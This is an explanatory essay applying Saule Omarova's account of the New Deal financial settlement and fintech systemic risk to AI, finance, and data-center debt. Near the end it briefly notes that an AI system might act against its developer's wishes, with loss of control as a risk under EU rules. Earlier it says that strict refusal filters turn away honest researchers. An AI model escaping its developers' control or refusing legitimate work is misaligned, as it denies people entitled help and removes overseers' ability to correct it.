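# Saule Omarova's "New Tech v. New Deal" as a template for regulating AI

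## What is the New Deal settlement, and why does Omarova say it is failing?

The New Deal settlement is the way the United States has divided responsibility for finance since the 1930s. Private firms decide where money goes and which risks to take, and the government keeps the financial system as a whole stable. The legal scholar Saule Omarova introduced the term in *New Tech v. New Deal* (2019), an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. She argues that the division was unstable from the start, that it has been weakening since the 1980s, and that new financial technology could end it.

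Omarova specialises in banking law and taught at Cornell when she wrote the article. She is now at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2021 President Joe Biden nominated her to be Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks, and withdrew the nomination that December at her request.

Omarova writes about fintech, the digital technologies used to provide financial services, such as cryptocurrencies, online lending platforms, and automated investment advice. Legal scholars had mostly studied these applications one at a time or listed concerns for regulators. Omarova asks how the applications together affect the public's ability to keep the financial system stable. Machine learning appears in the article as one of the technologies behind fintech. Using the article as a template for regulating AI in general is a reconstruction that goes further than Omarova does.

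### The bargain

After the stock market crash of 1929 and the Depression that followed, Congress rebuilt American financial law. It made disclosure the basis of securities regulation, insured bank deposits and separated commercial banks from investment banks. The New Deal settlement is the principle Omarova thinks these reforms share. It was never a formal agreement, so it is best judged as an interpretation, by how well it explains the way the rules fit together.

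On the private side of the New Deal settlement, a bank decides whether to lend to a factory or to a property developer, and an investor decides whether to buy the developer's bonds. The government polices fraud and writes rules of fair dealing, but it mostly does not judge whether the loan or the bond is a good idea. Omarova writes that the government has little power to keep a risky product off the market if the seller adequately discloses the risks. She admits exceptions. Small investors cannot buy directly into hedge funds, and bank supervisors limit how much a bank may borrow and how far it may concentrate its risks, though they do not choose its borrowers.

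The same outlook shaped the agencies. Congress drew firm lines between banks, securities firms and other kinds of company, and assigned different sectors to different agencies. Each agency looks at its own firms and products, which Omarova calls a micro-level view. She argues that this view rests on a fallacy of composition, the assumption that a system must be sound if each of its parts is. For example, one fund can protect itself by selling a falling asset, but if every fund does so at once, the price collapses and they all lose.

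The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a federal agency, repays insured depositors when a bank fails. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, can lend in an emergency, both to banks and in wider financial markets. So the government, which the settlement treats as an outside regulator, also participates in the financial system and has its own money at stake.

This arrangement creates moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose a bank's owners have put in $5 and insured depositors $95, and the bank can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $20 or losing $30. The bet loses $5 on average. But the owners, who decide whether to make it, can lose only their own $5 because the insurer covers the other $25, so they gain $7.50 on average. The depositors are safe either way and have no reason to object.

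If a regulator required the owners to put in $30, they would bear the whole loss. The bet would then cost them $5 on average, so they would not take it. This is why Omarova treats regulation as essential to the bargain. The public has promised to cover losses from decisions it does not make, and rules are its main way to limit those losses. If the rules weaken while the promise stays in place, firms have an incentive to take more risk at the public's expense.

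### Private finance on public credit

Omarova uses the term "public accommodation" for the state's explicit or implicit support for financial claims that private firms create. Deposit insurance and emergency lending are the visible part of this support, but she thinks it extends well beyond them, from the banks through the capital markets to lightly regulated firms that act like banks. She draws the underlying theory from earlier work with her Cornell colleague Robert Hockett.

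Hockett and Omarova argue in *The Finance Franchise* (2016) that banks generate credit, rather than collecting savings and passing them on to borrowers as the textbook picture has it. When a bank approves a $100,000 loan, it records the loan as an asset and credits the borrower's account with a new $100,000 deposit, without first raising that money from savers. The borrower can spend the deposit because other people accept it as equal to dollars, which they do because the state backs it. Hockett and Omarova therefore compare the system to a franchise, in which the public is the franchisor, its credit is the product, and banks are the licensed outlets that sell the product and keep a profit.

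Economists disagree about the first step. *Banks are not intermediaries of loanable funds*, a Bank of England paper by Jakab and Kumhof, supports it. They compared a model in which banks pass on savings with one in which banks create deposits by lending, and found that the deposit-creation model predicts larger and faster swings in lending. Real bank balance sheets are very volatile, and Jakab and Kumhof found almost no support in the data for other explanations. Defenders of the older view, that banks pass on savings, answer that a bank still has to finance its loans by borrowing from someone. When the borrower spends the new deposit and the money moves to another bank, the first bank must find the funds to pay.

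This dispute matters less to the New Deal settlement than one might expect, because the guarantee is enough to create moral hazard and exists under either theory. The franchise view matters mainly for the question of who is entitled to decide where credit goes. As the law professor Jodi Short explained in a review for Jotwell (2017), if private lenders are dispensing a public resource, the public may make collective political choices about where that resource goes. Someone who thinks banks lend out private savings will find that conclusion much harder to accept.

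In *Central Banking and Finance*, a short essay, Hockett and Omarova also make a practical argument against leaving those choices to private firms. They distinguish modulation, controlling the total amount of credit, from allocation, deciding where it goes. Central banks have tried to modulate credit while leaving its allocation to the market. Hockett and Omarova think this cannot work, because "good modulation requires good allocation." It can be rational for each investor to bet on short-term price movements instead of financing a factory. If enough of them do so, credit piles up in financial assets, and their prices rise far beyond what the rest of the economy can support. The government then has to counter the effects of allocation decisions it left to the market, while controlling only the total amount of credit.

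The whole diagnosis depends on this claim, and the essay only sketches the case for it. A defender of the existing division could reply that tighter limits on borrowing would stop most booms without any official choosing between factories and houses. Hockett and Omarova doubt that such limits are enough. If they are wrong, the settlement needs only better enforcement.

### How the settlement wore away

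Omarova describes the decades since the New Deal as a continuous renegotiation of the line between private freedom and public control. Firms keep pushing for more room to create and trade financial claims, and regulators mostly react afterwards. Omarova sees this pattern as the result of a political choice about which side gets to act first, though people tend to treat it as a fact of nature.

Technology helped the firms push. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Simple derivatives are ancient, but in the 1980s computers let financial firms write and price them on an enormous scale, to protect themselves against losses and to speculate. Securitization grew in the same decade. A firm pools thousands of mortgages or credit card loans and sells bonds backed by the borrowers' repayments. Other firms bundled those bonds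 and sold new bonds backed by the bundles, and by the early 2000s this market had reached an unprecedented size. Omarova points out that these were technology products too, though few people saw them that way because the banks owned the software and kept it in-house.

Many of the new products also appealed to firms because they allowed regulatory arbitrage, which means structuring an activity so that unwelcome rules do not apply to it. This gave rise to shadow banking, markets that do much of what banks do without the same oversight. Regulators also helped these markets grow. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the agency that Biden later chose Omarova to run, used informal decisions to widen banks' powers to deal in derivatives, and the Federal Reserve loosened limits on transactions between banks and their affiliated companies.

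Meanwhile, the public's commitments grew. In *Fintech as a Systemic Phenomenon*, a short summary of the article, Omarova argues that when regulation lags behind firms, the public's backing of risk outgrows its control over that risk. This widening gap is what she means by erosion. It became obvious in 2008, when the structures that firms had built on risky American mortgages collapsed and the public had to deal with the consequences of decisions that private firms had made and profited from.

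Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest reform of American financial law since the New Deal. The act made the stability of the whole system an explicit goal and set up oversight for it. Omarova credits the act for that but thinks it left the basic division of roles unchanged. The separate agencies survived almost intact. For derivatives, the act required more disclosure, standardized contracts and central clearing, where one institution stands between buyers and sellers. Private actors still decided where capital went. In her view, the act even made the tension worse, because it confirmed the old division just after the crisis had exposed it.

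This history shows well enough that public backing outgrew public control, but it is less clear that the division of roles was at fault. Some of Omarova's own evidence points to a more ordinary failure, since the two agencies that relaxed their rules could have kept them. She would presumably answer that if an arrangement gives firms a permanent incentive to wear down their regulators, they will eventually succeed. That is plausible, but it is a claim about politics that needs more evidence than a short recap of the crisis.

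### Fintech and the removal of "frictions"

Fintech arrives in a system that was already out of balance. Omarova's first concern is that its promoters describe finance as a set of engineering problems. In their account, payments are slow, advice is expensive, middlemen take a cut, and better software will remove these "frictions" to everyone's benefit. They treat cyberattacks and gaps in the law as temporary problems that better code or quicker rule-writing will fix. She cites an industry insider who defined blockchain, the shared transaction record behind Bitcoin, as "a technological solution to a political problem."

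Omarova replies that finance was never politically neutral, and that moving it onto computers hides its politics without removing them. Her best illustration is in *Written Testimony of Saule T. Omarova* (2018), given to the Senate Banking Committee on a Treasury report about fintech. The law requires banks to protect their customers' records, so they restrict what outside data companies can see. The Treasury counted these restrictions among the obstacles to innovation and wanted to relieve banks of liability for what the outside companies did with the data. Omarova objected that bank examiners do not oversee those companies, which could use or sell the records for their own profit. The restrictions protected customers. Removing them may still be the right decision, but it moves a risk from one group of people to another, and whether that is fair is not an engineering question.

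Her larger worry is that fintech reduces frictions that usefully restrain the financial system. Delay and expense limit how many claims firms can create and how often they can trade them. Reducing these limits strengthens the techniques by which financial markets already grow, which Omarova calls pooling, layering, acceleration and compression. Private firms build most of the new tools for their own use, so they can create more risk, with no guarantee that public capacity to contain it will keep up. At the extreme, she imagines markets that trade assets with no connection to any real business. The public would then have to support a larger and more volatile system even though finance no longer channeled investment into the rest of the economy, which was the reason for supporting it.

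Omarova does not predict that this will happen. She says it is too early for definite conclusions, and she allows that fintech might instead offer a chance to correct the imbalance. Her "settlement" covers only finance, and the article is not a history of the New Deal. It also leaves out privacy, cybersecurity, money laundering and consumer fraud, and spends little time on the technology's benefits.

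Omarova says in a footnote that "New Tech v. New Deal" contains "no specific policy recommendations or regulatory proposals," because good proposals first require a deeper analysis of the problem. She does say that the public will have to change the overall balance of power, since fixing fintech's problems one at a time would leave that balance intact. She leaves how to do this to later work, beginning with *Technology v. Technocracy* (2020).

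## How does financial technology, including AI, add to systemic risk?

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until a whole system fails, not just one firm or product. Omarova argues that fintech adds to it by making financial claims cheaper to create and faster to trade. Her explanation focuses on secondary markets, where investors trade existing claims, rather than the markets where companies raise new money.

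### Why secondary markets

A company that sells bonds to build a factory spends the money outside the financial system. It has no reason to borrow more than it can use, which limits how many bonds it issues. Omarova calls this limit a safety valve. Secondary markets have no equivalent, because any number of traders can sign contracts on the price of the company's bonds without the company issuing more. Rules and the need for collateral limit these contracts, but the needs of the wider economy do not. Where the state backs such claims, the public's exposure grows with their volume.

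She also thinks that trading now often drives lending, instead of the other way round. In the early 2000s, investors wanted mortgage bonds and the firms that made those bonds needed mortgages to back them, so lenders made more and riskier loans.

Omarova accepts that secondary markets are useful because they let investors sell when they need cash and help to set prices. A large volume of claims is not dangerous in itself, since an airline that uses derivatives to fix its fuel costs is safer. She therefore uses four mechanisms to try to explain how growth makes the financial system fragile.

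### The four mechanisms

Pooling means combining similar assets so that a firm can issue new claims on the combination. A mutual fund, for example, pools the shares of many companies and sells shares in the pool. Layering means building claims on other claims, so that each claim's value depends on the one beneath it, as when a fund buys shares in other funds.

Suppose a bank pools $100 million of loans and sells $100 million of bonds that pass on the borrowers' repayments. Holders of $80 million of the bonds get paid first, and holders of the other $20 million take the first losses in return for higher interest. A second firm buys the risky $20 million and issues $20 million of new bonds on it. (In practice it would mix in risky bonds from many other pools.) Other investors then bet on the new bonds with derivatives that cover $150 million, which they can do without owning any. The claims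 built on the original $100 million of loans now total $270 million.

Suppose the borrowers fail to repay $10 million. The risky bonds lose half their value, and so do the new bonds that depend on them. The investors who sold the derivatives as protection owe half the amount covered, or $75 million. So a $10 million loss on loans leads to $75 million of payments between people who may never have dealt with a borrower. The buyers of protection gain what the sellers lose, so the bets destroy no wealth by themselves. The danger is that some sellers cannot pay, and nobody knows in advance which ones. In 2008 the US government rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold a vast amount of such protection and could not pay what it owed.

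Acceleration means raising the speed, and so the volume, of trading. The obvious example is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second to collect tiny gains. Standard contracts also speed up trading, because traders no longer have to negotiate every term.

Compression means replacing many trades or obligations with one. If firm A owes firm B $100 million and B owes A $98 million, they can cancel the overlap and leave a single debt of $2 million. This makes both firms safer, since B now loses at most $2 million if A fails. But A now needs only $2 million in cash to settle. If it has $100 million, and its later trades offset each other to the same degree, it can trade fifty times as much as it could without compression. An outsider who sees the $2 million debt learns very little about the trading behind it.

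Omarova argues that regulators see the first effect of compression but tend to miss the second. More generally, she argues that the four mechanisms make it harder to see who will bear a loss and leave less time to react to it. Investors who cannot tell what their assets are worth have good reason to sell when everyone else does. This convincingly explains how fragility can arise, but she calls it a preliminary taxonomy and does not measure how much risk each mechanism adds. Only data could show, for instance, whether firms use the room that compression gives them.

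### Bitcoin, online lending and automated advice

Bitcoin is Omarova's purest example of a financial asset tied to no production. Unlike a share, which is a claim on a company's profits, a bitcoin is a claim on nothing and is worth whatever the next buyer will pay. Its price rose from six cents in July 2010 to more than $19,000 in December 2017. That month two large Chicago exchanges listed Bitcoin futures, contracts that let traders bet on its later price. The exchanges certified the contracts themselves, so they didn't have to ask a regulator for approval. Omarova thought funds tracking Bitcoin might follow. In January 2024 American regulators allowed funds that hold Bitcoin to trade on stock exchanges, and by the end of that year traders could buy options on those funds, which added another layer of claims on Bitcoin.

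Omarova is wrong that the supply of Bitcoin grows simply as a result of trading in it. The software releases new coins on a fixed schedule and caps the total at 21 million, however much people trade. But there is no natural limit to how many claims on Bitcoin people can create, or how many other tokens they can invent. By one estimate she cites, firms raised more than $5.6 billion in 2017 by selling new tokens, often to buyers who hardly looked at the business behind them.

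The original Bitcoin system restrains trading in one respect. Every payment moves coins in full, so users cannot net their debts or spend coins they do not own. Omarova describes this as acceleration without compression. Developers soon looked for a way around this limit. The Lightning Network, for example, lets users pay each other back and forth outside the shared record and enter only the final balance. Developers present this as a technical fix for a slow system, but in Omarova's view it also brings back the ability to trade on credit and out of public view, which the slow system had made difficult.

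Online lending platforms such as Prosper, which started in the United States in 2005, originally matched borrowers directly with people who had savings to lend, without a bank in between. Within a decade, hedge funds, banks and insurers had become the main buyers of the loans. Many of them bought with borrowed money and then securitized the loans, and the platforms turned to riskier borrowers to meet investors' demand. After Omarova wrote her paper, LendingClub, another leading American platform, stopped letting small investors fund its loans at the end of 2020 and bought a bank early in 2021. So she was right about where the business was heading. Her comparison with subprime mortgages is weaker, because she shows who financed the loans but doesn't show that there were enough of them to endanger the wider system.

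Automated advisers ask clients about their goals and then invest their money by algorithm, usually in cheap index funds. Omarova expects them to bring new savings into the market, which gives firms more to pool and layer. She also worries that advisers using similar algorithms may move everyone's money in or out of the same assets at once. That could happen, but an adviser that keeps a client's portfolio at fixed proportions has to buy shares after they fall, which steadies the market. The danger comes from algorithms or frightened clients that sell when prices fall.

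### What happened after 2019

In January 2019 the European Union's securities and banking authorities both advised that crypto was too small to threaten financial stability. Omarova replied in a footnote that they had misunderstood how fintech scales, because a small market can become the base for much larger ones. In *Regulating Fintech*, the legal scholar Magnuson (2018) had made the related complaint that the reforms after 2008 rested on an outdated idea of financial services.

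The first big test favored the regulators. In May 2022 TerraUSD, a token designed to stay at one dollar, collapsed along with its sister token Luna, wiping out about $40 billion of market value. Several crypto lenders failed that summer, and the exchange FTX went bankrupt in November. The losses fell mainly on people who held crypto, because most banks had little direct stake in it. The clearest exception was Silvergate, a small California bank that served crypto firms. Its crypto customers' deposits dropped from $11.9 billion to $3.8 billion in the last three months of 2022. Silvergate borrowed $4.3 billion from a Federal Home Loan Bank, one of a group of lenders that Congress set up to support housing, and announced in March 2023 that it would wind itself down. The damage stayed small, but a crypto bank was still able to draw on public support.

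The events of that same March are harder to reconcile with the view that size is what matters. Silicon Valley Bank had lost money on long-term bonds as interest rates rose, and on March 9 its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a single day. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, then disclosed that about $3.3 billion of USDC's roughly $40 billion in reserves was at the failed bank. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value, which for USDC is one dollar. Deposit insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor, and USDC fell below 90 cents. On March 12 the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced that they would protect all of the bank's depositors in full, including Circle, and USDC soon returned to a dollar.

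Officials guaranteed Silicon Valley Bank's deposits to stop runs on other banks, not to save a stablecoin. Rising interest rates, not fintech, had weakened the bank, and Circle had promised to cover any shortfall itself. Still, the public guarantee protected the reserves of an uninsured private token. Omarova had this kind of link in mind, and regulators could not have found it by measuring the size of the crypto market.

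Congress passed the first federal law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of tokens, in cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasury debt and a few similar assets, and must publish their holdings monthly. The tokens carry no federal guarantee. The act leaves much of the detail to regulators and takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. It should prevent a repeat of TerraUSD, which had no such reserves. It does less to prevent a repeat of what happened to USDC in 2023, since issuers may still keep money in bank deposits above the insurance limit. If one of those banks failed, the government would again have to decide whether to cover uninsured deposits. The potential losses would be larger than in 2023, because stablecoins in circulation had reached about $300 billion by late 2025.

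### AI inside finance

Omarova's argument applies to AI most directly when banks and investment funds use it, because the public already stands behind much of what they do. The fullest list of the dangers comes from a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, start from five known sources of financial crises:

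- institutions that owe money on demand but hold assets they cannot sell quickly
- many institutions exposed to the same risk
- networks of debts between institutions
- services with too few suppliers
- heavy borrowing

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues then ask which features of AI could make each source of systemic risk worse. Their report covers eleven existing features and two possible future ones, including a loss of human control. In a shorter policy note, they single out five. A few companies supply most of the advanced models, so a failure at one could hit many institutions that cannot easily switch. Similar models may lead their users to buy and sell together. Supervisors may struggle to follow complex systems and so miss growing risks. People who see AI do well in calm times may trust it with decisions nobody has tested it on, then abandon it abruptly after a visible mistake.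 Finally, AI's speed leaves less time to stop a process that has gone wrong.

Cecchetti and colleagues' list is expert judgment, and they describe it as speculative. They explain why each feature could matter but do not estimate how much. The current uses they report are fairly modest. Asset managers mostly use AI to support human decisions, and the few funds that advertise their use of AI have done no better or worse than their competitors.

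Only one of the five features, speed, corresponds closely to one of Omarova's four mechanisms. The use of similar models resembles her worry about automated advisers, but dependence on a few suppliers and misplaced trust have little to do with creating financial claims on other claims. Her account of incentives applies better to AI. Cecchetti and colleagues also trace excessive risk-taking to public safety nets, together with the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. But they reach a milder conclusion in the policy note, where they write that adjusting existing tools, such as capital and liquidity requirements, is probably enough, although they allow that dependence on a few AI providers may call for more fundamental changes.

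### A model of an AI-driven run

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) uses game theory to study how speed and similarity would affect a crisis. In the model, each investor must decide whether to run, by selling assets or withdrawing money, or to stay. Running pays zero. Staying costs *c*, and brings in *b* if the system survives. A crisis happens when the share of investors who run reaches θ, the strength of the system. Investors have only imperfect information about θ and do not know what the others will do.

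An investor on the borderline between running and staying thinks that any share of runners, from none to all, is equally likely. The system then survives with probability θ, so staying is worth θ*b* − *c* on average. When θ is less than *c*/*b*, this value is negative and investors run.

If AI gives investors more precise private information, the threshold below which they run stays the same, but their behavior around it becomes more extreme. Almost nobody runs when the state of the system is above the threshold, which avoids some needless selling, but everybody runs when it is below. Shared data and similar models add another danger, because investors who all follow the same signals can start a run that the state of the system did not make inevitable.

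Faster exits raise the threshold of strength below which a run happens. Suppose investors who use AI always get out in time, while human investors who try to run succeed only with probability *p*. If AI investors make up a share μ of the market, the threshold becomes (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]. For illustration, let *c*/*b* be 0.4 and *p* be 0.5. The threshold is then 0.2 with only human investors and rises to 0.3 when half the market uses AI, so a system with a strength of 0.25 survives in the first case and fails in the second.

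Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably make ordinary days calmer and extreme events worse. They think the authorities can reduce the danger, for example by committing in advance to lend automatically when prices fall by a certain amount. Investors would then have less reason to pull out for fear that prices will fall further. Omarova anticipated something like this when she wrote that extremely fast markets would need an equally fast public rescuer. But an automatic rescue is still a public guarantee, so under her framework it adds to moral hazard, which Danielsson and Uthemann's model leaves out.

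The model shows what follows if AI investors are faster and better informed, but it is not evidence that they have behaved this way in a real crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares the actual quarterly holdings of large American investment managers, scoring each pair from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical proportions. The average score rose from 0.089 before late 2016, when Meng and Chen date the first wave of deep learning in asset management, to 0.100 in the years to 2022. The increase is small, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, such as the growth of index funds. Quarterly figures are also too infrequent to show whether managers sell together within minutes. Meng and Chen also estimate that AI could enlarge extreme losses by 18 to 54 percent, but this estimate depends on their own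 theoretical model.

Regulators are currently most worried about cyberattacks, a danger that Omarova's article sets aside. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. In an August 2026 letter to the G20 finance ministers, he warned about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, and named cyberattacks as the most immediate concern. He urged governments to support the safe release of such models and told financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack (FSB, 2026). Reuters reported that he also pointed to the financial sector's dependence on a handful of technology companies and said that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models (Seers, 2026).

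Bailey's warning is a senior regulator's judgment about a threat, not a measurement of damage. If he is right, though, AI could endanger the financial system without anyone creating or trading a new financial claim. The companies that build the models mostly fall outside financial regulation. The letter also gives a more familiar warning that borrowed money, high share prices and optimism about AI could together worsen a market fall.

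## Does Omarova's diagnosis fit AI outside finance?

Omarova's general complaints about how governments regulate new technology carry over well to AI outside finance, but her account of how risk multiplies, and of why the public is entitled to control it, carries over much less. No published work appears to apply her whole framework to AI in general, so this comparison is a reconstruction. The closest work is *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* by Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), which considers the risks of AI as a technology and not only in particular applications. Omarova similarly looked beyond single fintech products to the system they form.

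### What carries over

In AI, as in finance, one group chooses risks that fall largely on another. An AI developer decides what to train a model for, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it. If a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm.

The fallacy of composition is just as easy to commit. Suppose ten employers each screen job applicants with a different AI tool, and each tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the tools make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model, and it repeats its mistakes, the chance is one in ten. A regulator who tested the tools one by one would find the same error rate in both cases. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic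 Risk*, call this kind of shared dependence a monoculture and warn that biased output from one leading model could spread through hiring, lending and content moderation.

Technical language can also hide political choices in AI, as Omarova thinks it does in fintech. Developers often report safety as a number, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses. A stricter filter stops more misuse, but it also turns away more biologists and security researchers with honest questions. How many of them to turn away to prevent one attack is a political choice that no measurement can settle.

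These parallels are sound, but they aren't specific to finance. The owners of a chemical plant also choose risks that fall on their neighbors, and the ordinary case for regulating pollution doesn't need a theory of the New Deal. Omarova's article adds to that case only if her four mechanisms, or the public guarantee behind them, also exist in AI.

### The four mechanisms

| Mechanism | Closest counterpart in AI | Fit |
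|---|---|---|
| Layering | Companies build many applications on a few general-purpose models | Fairly good: a flaw in one model can reach every application built on it |
| Acceleration | AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, act faster than people can check them, and AI-assisted research shortens the wait for the next model | Fairly good, though faster research can also produce better safeguards |
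| Pooling | Developers train one model on the writing of millions of people | Loose: the writers usually hold no claim on the model |
| Compression | None | Poor: engineers talk of compressing a model, but they mean making the file smaller, not canceling debts |

Even the good matches are weaker than they look. In the earlier example of layered bonds, a $10 million loss on loans led to $75 million of payments because contracts fixed how each layer's losses depended on the layer below. Nothing similar fixes how an application's flaws depend on the model underneath it. The company that makes the application can add its own checks or switch to another model, so a flaw in the model may do less harm to users. It may also do more harm if the company uses the model for something its developer never tested.

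Cost is a bigger difference. Two traders can create a new financial claim with little more than a signature and some collateral, but training a leading AI model takes a data center. That costs an estimated $50 to $60 billion for each gigawatt of capacity, according to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*, and requires chips and electricity that others also want. In Omarova's terms, training a model looks more like borrowing to build a factory, which she thought had a natural safety valve, than like trading derivatives.

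The analogy holds in part because, once an AI model exists, applications and agents that use it can multiply much faster than factories can. A trained model is a file that is easy to copy. The chips that trained it can later run many copies at once, and anyone who steals the file avoids the cost of training. But every running copy occupies a chip and draws power, so the total is physically limited in a way that side bets on a bond are not. AI therefore has a constraint on growth that Omarova thinks secondary markets lack, although this constraint does little to stop the spread of a dangerous model that has already been trained.

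### No bargain and no lender of last resort

The government supervises banks partly because it also backs them financially. AI has no such founding bargain. No public fund covers a developer's losses the way deposit insurance covers a bank's depositors, and the government never agreed to keep the AI industry stable.

Developers can still have an incentive to take too much risk. Suppose a company worth $20 billion releases a model that causes $100 billion of damage. Even if a court holds the company fully liable, its owners can lose only the $20 billion. The other $80 billion falls on the taxpayer or on the victims, who never agreed to the risk. The bank owners in the earlier example could also leave losses to others, in their case because the state had insured their depositors.

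Hockett and Omarova argue that the public may set terms for banks because banks lend on the public's credit. An AI developer funded by private investors could answer that it does not rely on the public's credit. The case for controlling it would then have to rest on the harm it may do to others. Potential harm is a good basis for regulation, but it leads less directly to public control over what a company builds.

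Rescue is also harder outside finance. Much of the danger in a bank run comes from the expectation of failure. Once depositors know that the central bank will lend enough to pay them all, most no longer want to withdraw. A promise of money won't contain a pathogen that someone has designed with AI's help and released, or retrieve a stolen model that thieves have copied. Financial crises do lasting damage too. About 10 million Americans lost their homes in the 2008 crisis and nearly 9 million lost their jobs, as Ramzanali recalls in *After the AI Crash* (2026), but the authorities at least had a tool that could stop the panic from spreading.

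Omarova complains that regulators usually react after private firms have acted. In finance, a late reaction can still work, though not without losses. It might not work at all for the worst AI harms, so the case for acting beforehand is stronger there than in finance. Some AI harms can still be remedied afterward, as when a developer withdraws a faulty customer-service model and compensates the people it misled.

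Finally, an AI system might act against the wishes of the firm that developed it, which a security cannot do. Hacker and colleagues explain that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, guidance from July 2025 that helps developers show they comply with EU law, lists loss of control among the main risks they must assess. Omarova's remedy for moral hazard works through incentives and limits on firms, which can still affect whether a developer builds or releases a risky system but cannot make the system controllable if nobody knows how to control it. A bank can stop taking a risk by selling the asset or closing the position, while a developer might not have an equally reliable way to stop.

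### Paying for data centers

AI's physical costs weaken the analogy with finance, but AI companies are borrowing to meet them, and that borrowing is the closest match to what Omarova describes. In March 2026 Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research center, put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $700 billion for the year. He cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the industry would need $650 billion of annual revenue to justify five years of such investment. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and Anthropic $4 billion, though by March 2026 each was reporting sales at a yearly rate of about $19 billion.

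Some of this money returns to the company that invested it. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, and the developer looks more valuable because it has attracted a large investor, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. Other money comes through pooling and layering in the literal sense, from special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that hold the data centers and the debts, and from bonds that package this debt for investors.

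Guarantees add another link between AI companies. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could guarantee a $250 billion loan for an OpenAI data center campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). A private guarantee wouldn't commit the public to anything. But Nvidia would most likely have to pay during a slump in AI spending, when its own sales were falling. AIG's guarantees had the same weakness in 2008.

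In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, then retreated after a public outcry. Weeks later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards." Both remarks appear in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report by Matthew Scherer. Neither remark is a promise, but an implicit guarantee can exist without one if investors believe that the government would find a collapse too painful to allow.

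Ramzanali and Scherer both oppose a bailout, but Ramzanali thinks a crash could spread through the whole economy, as the housing crash did in 2008, while Scherer argues that technology companies are not like banks and that their failure would not cause comparable contagion. Scherer has a point about the companies themselves, since AI developers don't hold people's deposits. The argument is weaker for their lenders, because much "private" credit comes from life insurers and from funds that manage ordinary people's pensions, as Ramzanali points out. If enough AI debt has reached institutions that the government already protects, a public backstop exists even though nobody voted for it. This is the kind of spreading accommodation that Omarova describes. Whether it has grown large enough to matter depends on who holds the debt, which is hard to find out because the financing is so complex.

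In the summer of 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission signaled that it would exempt certain data center debt from key requirements for securitization. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue that this makes it easier to package risky AI debt and sell it throughout the financial system. The move fits the pattern Omarova found before 2008, when agencies helped new markets grow by relaxing their own rules.

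Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer are less convincing about their main target, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The bill, which the Senate passed in November 2026 and sent to the House, would make it easier to build data centers and energy projects. They admit that it has no explicit bailout language, but call it a covert bailout, the law professor Cheryl Block's term for help that comes through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition instead of cash. Raskin and Karlsson (2026) make a similar charge in *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA*. But easier permits do not cover anyone's losses or guarantee anyone's debts. They might enlarge a future loss by helping companies build more data centers than they can use. In Omarova's terms, the bill would weaken public control without extending a public guarantee.

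Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer note that investors began to abandon AI stocks that November, while this debate was going on. On November 20 the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that monitors corporate influence on government, urged Democrats to reject public funds for the industry in advance and under any circumstances, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). If investors believed such a pledge, they would lend more carefully. But one Congress cannot bind the next, which might be facing a recession.

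Falling share prices alone do not show whether a guarantee exists, because shareholders take those losses, as they are meant to under the New Deal settlement. The test would come if large borrowers stopped paying and their lenders asked for help.

All of this is about the money behind AI, and little of it concerns what the models do. The bubble could burst even if every model were harmless, and a profitable company with no debt could release a catastrophic one. Ramzanali limits his report to the economic consequences of over-investment and leaves aside crises such as mass unemployment or a national security incident. Better disclosure of data center debt would make a financial crash less likely, but it wouldn't keep a model from helping someone build a weapon.

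### What "systemic risk" means in EU law

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk," but defines it differently, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as health, security or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products and services that use the models.

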